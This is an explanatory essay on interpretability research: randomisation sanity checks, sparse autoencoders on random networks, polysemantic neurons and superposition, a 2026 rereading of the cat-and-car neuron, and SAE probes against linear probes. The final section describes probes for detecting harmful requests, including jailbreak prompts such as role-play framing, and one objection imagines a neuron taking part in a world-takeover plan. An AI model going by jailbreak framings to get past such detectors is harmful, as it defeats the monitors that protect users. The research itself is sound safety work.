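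*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* used the test to choose between two newer saliency methods. Randomising only the last block of the network changed its prediction for between a third and two thirds of the images, but the maps from one method, LeGrad, barely changed, with correlations above 0.93. The study therefore presented the other method's maps. It calls passing the test "a weak guarantee", because the test cannot show whether a map highlights a lesion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a checklist for reporting such maps, also treats both tests as necessary but insufficient.

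### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Seven years after the original paper, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the weight test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained SAEs on the normal model and on three versions with random weights. One version had the weights from before training. The other two had new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones, and only one of these two kept the trained word representations. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token.

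They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had another language model write an explanation of each. To score an explanation, the language model used it to judge whether the latent was active on the tokens marked in a passage. The score is an AUC, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. Measures of reconstruction quality were also broadly similar for trained and random versions. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which agrees with work from 2023 in which such scores separated trained from random one-layer networks.

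Heap and colleagues consider high average scores useful but insufficient, because they do not by themselves guarantee that the latents reflect anything the model learned. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. A latent that is active only on the word "lock" is easy to explain and scores well, but a random network can also produce one, because it turns the same word into similar activations each time. To detect such latents, they measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. The spread grew in the later layers of the trained model, as it should if the latents there represent more abstract concepts, while latents in the random versions stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

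The SAEs may also have been right about the random networks. Suppose a list of activations is *Dz*, where *z* is a short list of active concepts and *D* holds a direction for each. A layer with random weights *W* turns this into *WDz*, which has the same active concepts in new directions. An SAE could then recover real structure that came from the text and was preserved by the random layer. This is close to Yona and Greenfeld's argument about digits. It also fits an earlier result on chess, cited by Heap and colleagues, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the concepts important in chess may not appear as rarely in the data as words do in language, so a random network would have less structure from the data to pass on. Toy experiments gave some support both to this account and to another, in which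 random networks create such structure themselves. Heap and colleagues did not decide between the two.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the model, freezing its encoder or decoder and training only the rest. In five-latent probes, the frozen versions came within 3–8% of fully trained SAEs. A version whose decoder could change only slightly during training preserved the model's predictions about as well as ordinary SAEs, and sometimes better. This is more troubling for SAEs than the result on random models, because the structure of the text cannot explain why learning the dictionary adds so little.

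### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem, and count both the 2018 saliency maps and the SAEs on random networks as examples.

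They also ran their own test, passing 300 film reviews through BERT, a language model, after randomising all its weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The probe's success need not be a fluke, because even a random network preserves some information about which words a review contains. But it doesn't show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

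They propose running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights and treating the results as the null hypothesis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe is 85% accurate on the trained network and 60–70% accurate on each of 99 random copies. If training made no difference, the trained network would have had a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. Training then accounts for 15 to 25 of the 35 points above guessing. When Méloux and colleagues applied their version of the test to probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

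They call this "a very low bar". They consider the deeper problem to be that a method can pass and still give one of several incompatible explanations that fit the data equally well. They therefore want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against other plausible accounts of the computation.

### The five questions for this case

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) showed that Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps, on ordinary image tasks, are poor evidence about what a network has learned. It did not show that all saliency methods fail. Two others passed the randomisation test, and the result for integrated gradients depends on whether researchers keep the signs of the attribution values.

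Few researchers are known to have changed their methods because of the paper, though the lung-screening study is one documented case. Others probably changed without giving a reason, but nobody has counted the teams that gave up Guided Backprop. The paper's many citations don't show how many did, because some come from critics and from people who never used the method.

Others had already found part of the result. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Nie and colleagues, also from 2018, which showed that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input image and, under certain conditions, is unaffected by random weights. Without the randomisation test, researchers would therefore have learned about this problem with Guided Backprop months later at most, although a test that anyone can run on their own network was probably more persuasive than a proof.

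The verdict has only partly held up. The critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but Guided Backprop did well in the blurring test and on purpose-built tasks. If it is a useful method, the researchers who dropped it probably lost only a little, since they could use gradients or Grad-CAM instead.

Most of the paper's value seems to lie in its randomisation test. Heap and colleagues cite the paper as the source of their comparison, and the cattle study used the test to reject a misleading set of maps. But Méloux and colleagues trace comparisons with random networks both to this paper and to work on probes from 2018 and 2019, so SAE researchers might have thought of the same check without the saliency paper, perhaps somewhat later.

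## Single neurons as units of analysis, dropped and then reopened

As far as the record shows, the randomisation test led only a few researchers to change their methods, but a finding about single neurons redirected much of the field. Six years later, one of the researchers behind that finding argued that the group had misread its best-known example.

A neuron is one unit of a network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The output is the neuron's activation. The obvious way to study a network is to take its neurons one at a time and ask what activates each one.

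Early results made single neurons look like promising units of analysis. In 2017 a team at MIT compared neurons in image networks with pictures in which every pixel was labeled. Quartz's *MIT researchers can now track AI's decisions back to single neurons* reported that individual neurons could closely match high-level concepts. David Bau, a team member, took this as a sign that networks keep their concepts separate.

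### The cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, proposed studying networks neuron by neuron and connection by connection. They worked on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google released in 2014. To find out what a neuron did, they looked at the photographs that activated it most and at synthetic images optimised to activate it. Many neurons seemed to have a clear function, such as detecting curves at a particular angle. Some of the weights between neurons also made sense. For instance, one car detector took input from neurons that detected windows, car bodies and wheels.

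Other neurons were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron in a later layer responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to a description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023).

Polysemantic neurons make a model harder to monitor. Suppose the chatbot company finds a neuron that is active on requests about burglary. If the same neuron is active on Korean text, a filter that relies on it will also flag harmless requests in Korean. Polysemantic neurons also make the network harder to explain, because a neuron's activity doesn't show which of its meanings is present.

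### Five concepts in two neurons

The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks do this under some conditions.

With two neurons, a network can store two concepts without interference, one per neuron. It can store five if each concept is a combination of both activations and the combinations form a regular pentagon around zero. Suppose "apple" is at (1, 0), with "dog" and "heart" 72 degrees to either side, at about (0.31, 0.95) and (0.31, −0.95). The first neuron is then strongly active for apples and weakly active for dogs and hearts, so it looks polysemantic, and no neuron stands for "dog" alone.

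A later layer can still recover the concept. To score a concept such as "dog", it multiplies each of the two activations by the matching component of that concept's direction and adds the products. If only a dog is present, the score is 1 for "dog" and at most 0.31 for any other concept, so a threshold of 0.4 gives the right answer. If a dog and a heart are both present, the activations add up to (0.62, 0), which scores 0.62 for "apple", though no apple is present, and only 0.19 each for "dog" and "heart". Such mistakes do little harm when the concepts rarely occur together. A network with thousands of neurons also has room for far more concepts, because a space with many dimensions contains many more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions.

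*Zoom In* described one circuit that seemed to show this happening in a real network. A clear car detector in one layer fed into a set of neurons in the next layer that otherwise detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later layers could recover it.

Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemanticity. Two neurons could represent just two concepts, without superposition, and both could still respond to both concepts if the concepts' directions were not aligned with the neurons. A reader commenting on the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the neuron or direction may have one simple meaning the researcher did not think of. For example, someone who knows little thermodynamics might not recognise a direction that tracks entropy.

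### What the 2023 threshold measured

*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, examined how many neurons in GPT-2 XL had a describable meaning. GPT-2 XL is a language model from 2019 with 307,200 neurons. A newer model, GPT-4, wrote the explanations.

GPT-4 first read passages on which a neuron was highly active and wrote a short explanation of what they had in common. It then received only the explanation and some further text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The neuron's score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations, over a mix of passages that strongly activated the neuron and random passages. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7. At a correlation of 0.7, the predictions account for about half of the variation in the activations (0.7² = 0.49).

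A neuron could miss this threshold without being polysemantic. GPT-4 might have written a poor explanation or predicted the neuron's activations badly from a good one, or the neuron might follow a regular pattern that is hard to put into a sentence. A polysemantic neuron could also pass if the explanation named both of its meanings. The 1.7% therefore depends on both the neurons and how well GPT-4 could explain them and predict their activations in 2023, though it was easy to read as a measurement of the neurons alone.

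### Why Anthropic gave up on clean architectures

One response to polysemantic neurons is to build networks without them. Anthropic tried this in 2022 with a new activation function, the softmax linear unit. People could readily suggest a meaning for about 60% of neurons, up from about 35%, but the researchers suspected that the change also made some concepts harder to see.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, explains why the company stopped trying to eliminate polysemantic neurons by making activations sparse. The plan was to have so few neurons active at once that concepts could not overlap. The team then found counterexamples in which the loss used to train language models keeps neurons polysemantic even when activations are sparse.

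For example, suppose a network must predict the next word from a single neuron that is either on or off. There are four equally likely inputs, each followed by a different word. Superposition is impossible because there is no second neuron to combine with the first. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct word.

| The neuron is on for | Probability of the correct word | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
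|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 1 for that input, 1/3 for the other three | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Two inputs | 1/2 for all four | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under cross-entropy, the three poor guesses raise the loss more than the perfect one lowers it, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. Under squared error, the two neurons have equal loss. Bricken and colleagues similarly concluded that cross-entropy favours covering more concepts polysemantically over covering fewer cleanly, and that other losses need not.

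The argument is sound, but it only concerns how many inputs share a neuron, while the worry about polysemantic neurons is that their inputs are unrelated. In the example, the loss is 0.69 whichever two inputs share the neuron. If two of the inputs were breeds of cat, often followed by the same words, having those two share the neuron would lower the loss further. So training could favour neurons with several related meanings, which would be much less of a problem.

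Anthropic put its effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. Bricken and colleagues trained them on a small one-layer language model, in which one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The median neuron scored 0 on a scale of 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret it. The SAE latents scored much higher, and Olah became optimistic. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an introduction on a discussion site, quotes him as saying that superposition was now "primarily an engineering problem". In July 2024, an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread credited this work with very significant progress and raised the question of which other hurdles remained.

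SAEs also seemed to work on InceptionV1, the network where the trouble with single neurons had started. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to its early layers. The SAEs found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set already known from single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. These results are better evidence for superposition than the cat-and-car neuron, because they suggest that the network represents concepts that have no neuron of their own.

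By then few people still defended the idea that each neuron has one meaning. In a discussion under the heading *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, one commenter wrote that this idea now looked worse than the default guess that networks are hard to understand and have no easy decomposition. The negative view of single neurons was still standard in March 2026, when *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) opened by calling polysemanticity a key barrier to interpreting language models. By that time the SAEs that had replaced single neurons had problems too, having done worse than linear probes in several comparisons.

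### Sparse weights and a return to neurons

OpenAI reopened the architectural approach in 2025 with a different method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand non-zero in the most extreme case. Each neuron then has few connections, so it cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations. They also made the activations mildly sparse, with about one in four non-zero.

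To test whether this helped, they chose simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed the task to a fixed standard, then counted what was left. Among models that predicted text equally well overall, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary ones.

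The circuit for quotation marks is small. One neuron in the first layer detects the opening mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention component in a later layer then attends to the mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching closing mark.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and had not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Anthropic's counterexample still applies in principle, since the models train on cross-entropy, but it mattered less for these tasks than one might have expected. This is a reason not to drop a whole class of architectures because an argument shows that they could fail.

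Other researchers went back to the neurons of ordinary models. In language models, "neurons" usually means the units inside the MLP layers, which process each token separately. The research lab Transluce automatically generated descriptions of all 458,752 of these neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The descriptions averaged 0.61 on Transluce's quality score, slightly above the 0.55 for descriptions written by people.

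Arora, Wu and colleagues then compared neurons directly with SAEs in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026). They measured how many units are needed to account for a particular behaviour and found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. For subject-verb agreement, around a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Superposition had been the reason to expect the opposite, because if a network spreads each concept over many neurons, a circuit of neurons should be much larger than a circuit of latents.

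### Cammarata's rereading

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay against the view he had helped to establish. Its main claim, which he calls a working hypothesis, is that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

Cammarata begins with the cat-and-car neuron, which he now reads as a detector of V shapes. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw this in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours. He revised the essay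 on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

The reinterpretation makes predictions that the label "cats or cars" does not. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* mentions that the neuron fires for a fox's face but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. If it simply responded to animals and vehicles, foxes and dobermanns should activate it about equally.

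Cammarata also returns to the car circuit. If the network had stored "car" in the dog neurons, some later neuron should read the combination back out, and he reports that none does. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind. By his account, then, the field had little evidence for superposition in real circuits, though this does not apply to Gorton's curve detectors, which were found using a different method, SAEs.

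He proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then branches into related ones. In a language model, he watched a neuron that detected "iy" extend to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. Training favours neurons that cover several inputs, and related inputs are easier to combine, so his proposal fits the gap in Anthropic's counterexample.

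Some neurons appeared to respond to a mixture of unrelated things because of the tools used to study them. One neuron responded to the Titanic and to a number of passages that seemed unrelated to it. In many of those passages the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it only looked at the text before each token. *I Can See Everything*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a passage about another neuron, which fired on "pr" and on long strings of apparently random characters from web addresses. The strings contained "pr" words when decoded.

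The late layers of InceptionV1 were a harder case, since almost none of their neurons had made sense. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements since adopted to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and judges 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer to be easily interpretable. When he then varied the size over a 300-fold range, the neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Superposition predicts that smaller networks would instead pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

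### Why 1.7% and 90% are not like for like

The figures for language models spread furthest. Cammarata compares the 1.7% from 2023 with an estimate of about 90% for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Mowshowitz, who thinks well of the essay, warns that nobody has shown an "apples-to-apples" jump between the two figures. Hindustan Times gives a third figure, from a sample of GPT-2 XL neurons.

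| Source | What was counted | What had to be true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 project | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | GPT-4's explanation predicts the activations, with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, in Hindustan Times | 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL | The neuron has just one main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

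The first two rows concern the same model, so the difference between them cannot come from newer models having cleaner neurons. It is also too large to be sampling error, which for 70% of 500 is about four percentage points either way. The question changed, and so did the tools for answering it. It is much easier for a neuron to have one main meaning than to have activations that a short sentence predicts token by token. Anthropic's 2022 figure for ordinary language models, from people who only had to suggest a meaning, was an early sign of this. It was about 35%, twenty times OpenAI's figure a year later.

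The third row also uses a different unit, the pole, which is one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. A neuron's two poles can have different functions. If 90% of poles had a single function and the two poles of each neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have a single function at both poles. Even those neurons could have two unrelated functions, one at each pole, and both poles would still count as having a single function.

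Cammarata acknowledges much of this. Of the other poles in Qwen3-32B, he classifies about 7% as having two related functions and 2–4% as not yet understood, and he writes that the split depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. In small samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but early readers wanted at least a rough number.

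A fair comparison would be to write new explanations for the same GPT-2 XL neurons with current tools and score them by the 2023 procedure. If far more than 1.7% passed, the problem was the old explanations. If the share hardly changed, most neurons would have a main meaning that still leaves much of their activity unexplained.

### The objections

Mowshowitz quotes an observer who saw OpenAI staff from outside interpretability treat the essay as a historic event, while interpretability researchers called it fine. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

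Nanda objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. This is probably the most important objection, because a determined person can find a theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an enthusiastic summary, unintentionally illustrates this. It invents a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, and then suggests that Italy produces all of them. One could also say that Germany, or most large economies, produces nearly everything on the list.

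The remedy is to test a proposed meaning on examples that weren't used to come up with it. The V shape does well on this test, but "do it yourself" does badly, because nobody who knew that a neuron detected "iy" would have predicted "do it yourself". The neuron's history explains how the patterns came to share it, but for a monitor the neuron still has two meanings.

Nanda also told Hindustan Times that even if researchers can say what a neuron mostly does, it will be hard to guarantee that they know everything it does. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. According to Head Topics, he has also argued that understanding requires explaining how neurons connect into circuits. Cammarata agrees about circuits and thinks each explained neuron will make its neighbours easier to explain, but he says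 it is highly speculative to claim that this might be most of what the field needs.

Other critics doubted that the essay changes much. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) cites Chris Potts of Stanford, who called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could label most neurons and still not know how those neurons produce a single paragraph of text.

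In online experiments with 481 people, however, participants recognised a common visual pattern more reliably in explanations from learned dictionaries than in those from single neurons. This may only be because the two image networks tested, ResNet50 and VGG16, learned messy neurons, as the original InceptionV1 did, but it is still a reason not to assume that the retrained network is typical.

### The companion paper

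The more technical paper Cammarata had promised appeared on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, studied another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its neurons for each token.

To test how much weak activations matter, they first switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert neurons for each piece of text, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. A neuron therefore seems to affect the rest of the model mostly when it is strongly active, which supports Cammarata's habit of concentrating on strong activations. The result does not answer Nanda's point, because a computation that matters in one passage out of a million barely changes the average loss.

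They then looked at circuits to avoid part of the argument about what counts as one concept. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier components drove the neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped activations with the same role. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This is a better criterion than a researcher's sense of what belongs together. A neuron that treated cats and cars the same way would have one role, even if people considered them separate concepts.

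Finally, Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons that AI agents wrote after experimenting on the neurons. Given only a description, a model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because even "places in America" would distinguish text about Colorado from most random passages. In a harder test, a model used the description to guess the neuron's strong activations token by token. Removing a neuron damages its model's predictions, and replacing the neuron with the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with a description that merely fitted the examples it came from.

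The token-by-token test resembles the one from 2023, and its result of 73% is far above the figure of 1.7% for neurons that make sense. But the two numbers measure different things on different models, and the new test leaves out the weak activations that random passages contributed in 2023. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which makes the paper more cautious and more convincing than the essay's title. However, the paper comes from the same company, Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and gains if models turn out to be easy to interpret. IBTimes UK says the company was valued at $1.25 billion in February.

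### If the verdict was wrong

The early work ruled out less than people took from it. *Zoom In* and the 2023 project showed that examining the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, or asking GPT-4 to explain it, often fails to give the neuron a simple meaning. Superposition gave people a reason to think that no amount of looking would help, because the mixtures were arbitrary. That argument probably did more to end work on neurons than the observations did, since people have less reason to improve a search if they think there is nothing to find. The argument applied, at most, to neurons. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes MLPs as fairly sparse and tractable already, but expects that attention and the running total that passes between layers will need other tools.

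Anthropic dropped its work on clean architectures, and Tigges and colleagues write that belief in tangled neurons led much of the field to learned dictionaries. They also list papers from 2021 to 2026 by researchers who kept studying neurons. This continued work made the later correction easier, which is consistent with the models of scientific communities.

Others would have noticed polysemantic neurons soon enough without *Zoom In*, since Nguyen and colleagues had described neurons with several kinds of preferred image in 2016. OpenAI was also moving beyond single neurons before 2020. Its *Introducing Activation Atlases* presented a method for mapping what many neurons represent together. *Zoom In* added a memorable example and an interpretation of it. If that interpretation was wrong, a good part of the harm is due to *Zoom In*, even though polysemantic neurons had been observed before.

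The possible harm depends on how long the mistake lasted. In the worked example, 20 researchers who wrongly left a useful approach half a year early lost 20 units. If they stayed away for the three years between *Towards Monosemanticity* and Cammarata's essay, they would lose 120 units at the same rate. That estimate is too high for this case because not all of those years would have been productive. The V shape was already visible in 2020, but sorting through hundreds of thousands of language-model neurons required AI agents that did not exist in 2023. A team that had kept studying neurons with GPT-4 might well have gathered more evidence that neurons are hopeless as units of analysis.

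It is still unclear whether the verdict was wrong. The cat-and-car neuron is now a poor example of an arbitrary mixture, and the claim that neurons are too tangled to be useful looks weak after the work of Arora and colleagues and of Tigges and colleagues. The superposition hypothesis has held up better. Gorton's curve detectors still need an explanation, and a network could have mostly readable neurons while also storing further concepts across them. To settle how much of a neuron's activity a single meaning covers, it would help to run the fair comparison on GPT-2 XL and to have researchers outside Goodfire try grouping neurons by their circuits.

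The search for a way around polysemantic neurons also produced SAEs and the toy models of superposition. The 2023 project reported a discouraging number, but its method of writing an explanation and then testing whether it predicts the activations became a standard tool. Researchers used it to score SAE latents, including those from random networks, and Tigges and colleagues used a version of it to argue that the neurons had been interpretable from the start.

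## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Much of the field moved from single neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because people found SAE latents easier to interpret. In early 2025 it was still unclear whether being easier to interpret made SAEs more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues listed three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, each based on a single example, and knew of only two in which they had not helped. They and a team at Google DeepMind therefore tested SAEs on probing, where linear probes already offered a simple alternative. Both teams had hoped that SAEs would perform better.

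### Why researchers expected SAE probes to win

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind distinguish three things that a probe can learn from its training data. Noise consists of patterns that hold only for the training examples. Spurious correlations, such as a difference in length between harmful and harmless requests, hold throughout the dataset the examples came from but not elsewhere. The true signal holds everywhere. Training on more examples from the same dataset removes noise but not spurious correlations.

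A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, has about 3,500 weights. With 50 training examples, it can separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly in countless ways, many of which depend on noise or spurious correlations. A probe limited to 16 latents can overfit in far fewer ways. If the latents stand for concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, and harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of such concepts, the probe should find that combination and little else. Smith and colleagues made both assumptions when they planned their test.

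SAE probes also start at a disadvantage because an SAE loses some information when it reconstructs activations. Neither team expected them to beat linear probes given plenty of clean, balanced data. They hoped SAE probes would do better when examples are few, labels are wrong, or the test data differ from the training data, since a linear probe is then likely to learn the wrong thing.

### Tests on 113 datasets

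In their ICML paper, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some look easy, such as deciding whether a named athlete plays basketball, but others would be hard for people too, such as deciding whether a newspaper printed a given headline on its front page. They trained probes on the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have given them a slight advantage.

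All five baselines used the raw activations. One was logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. The others were logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour method that copies the labels of similar training examples, a method based on decision trees, and a small neural network.

SAEs come in many sizes, and a probe can use any number of latents. Someone who tries all the combinations and reports the one with the best test score will sometimes beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by imitating a researcher who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each task, they trained every baseline, kept the one with the highest AUC on separate validation data, and measured its AUC on the test data. Then they repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the baselines. The difference between the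 two test scores is the counterfactual value of SAE probes to that researcher.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The harder conditions were a more important test of SAE probes.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No improvement |
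| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No improvement |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test examples | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Worse |

The lower two rows compare single probes because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and so could not be used to choose a method. In the other conditions, the procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but those choices did not improve performance on average. The result for scarce data is probably the strongest evidence against the original argument, because a linear probe fits noise most easily when there are few examples.

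To create the shifted data, Kantamneni and colleagues translated some prompts, altered names in others, and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it was not active on the French phrase. The latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

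They also checked whether the SAE probes had relied on spurious latents. On three of the shifted tasks, they had a language model rank the top eight latents by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the shift had lowered it by much more. The larger problem was that relevant latents stopped working. The case for SAE probes had depended on a latent for the right concept continuing to work when the wording changed.

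Kantamneni and colleagues used a smaller Gemma model to compare eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs tended to perform slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Advantages that disappeared

Two members of the team had reported positive results from an early version of the project in a forum post after a two-week sprint. On about 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. The two recommended SAE probes as a useful addition to a researcher's toolkit. The paper reversed this conclusion with more datasets and a stricter comparison. Winning 27% of the time only helps researchers who can tell in advance when SAE probes will win, and the paper tested this by choosing the method on validation data.

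Anthropic had reported another positive result in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect requests related to bioweapons. They described the work as preliminary. SAE classifiers matched or slightly outperformed classifiers trained on raw activations on synthetic requests, but did slightly worse on a dataset labelled "human". Their largest advantage was on synthetic requests translated into other languages and encodings, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations.

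The SAE classifiers did best when they used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt instead of its activity on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of comparisons that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The baselines, however, were still using only the last token. Max-pooling works poorly on raw activations, because a single activation usually has no meaning of its own, so its highest value isn't informative. They therefore built a probe that learns which tokens matter:

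score = Σ *aₜ* (*xₜ · v*), with *aₜ* proportional to exp(*xₜ · q*)

Here *xₜ* is the list of activations at token *t*, the learned weights *v* score each token, and the learned weights *q* determine *aₜ*, how much that token counts. The *aₜ* add up to 1. With this method among the baselines, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

This suggests that the advantage Anthropic reported came partly from a weak baseline, since its raw-activation classifier had also used max-pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this directly without Anthropic's data. The result on translated requests is harder to dismiss, and it conflicts with the failure of the "living room" latent in French. Both results may be right, since Anthropic had trained its SAE on extra biology text, and an SAE with latents that respond to a concept in any language should help with translations. One dataset is not enough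 to establish this.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues studied a single task, detecting harmful requests, in more depth. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, also at layer 20, and trained their detectors on 4,046 examples. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public dataset, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests included one of four jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a character in a television show. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set had 3,850 examples from other collections, including harmless requests that look toxic, and used two jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

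They report the AUROC, another abbreviation for the AUC. A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 puts only about one in 1,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request in the wrong order.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the OOD set. Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could fit it and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the OOD set. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Despite having thousands of weights, the linear probe seems to have learned more of the true signal and less of the spurious correlations than the 20-latent probes.

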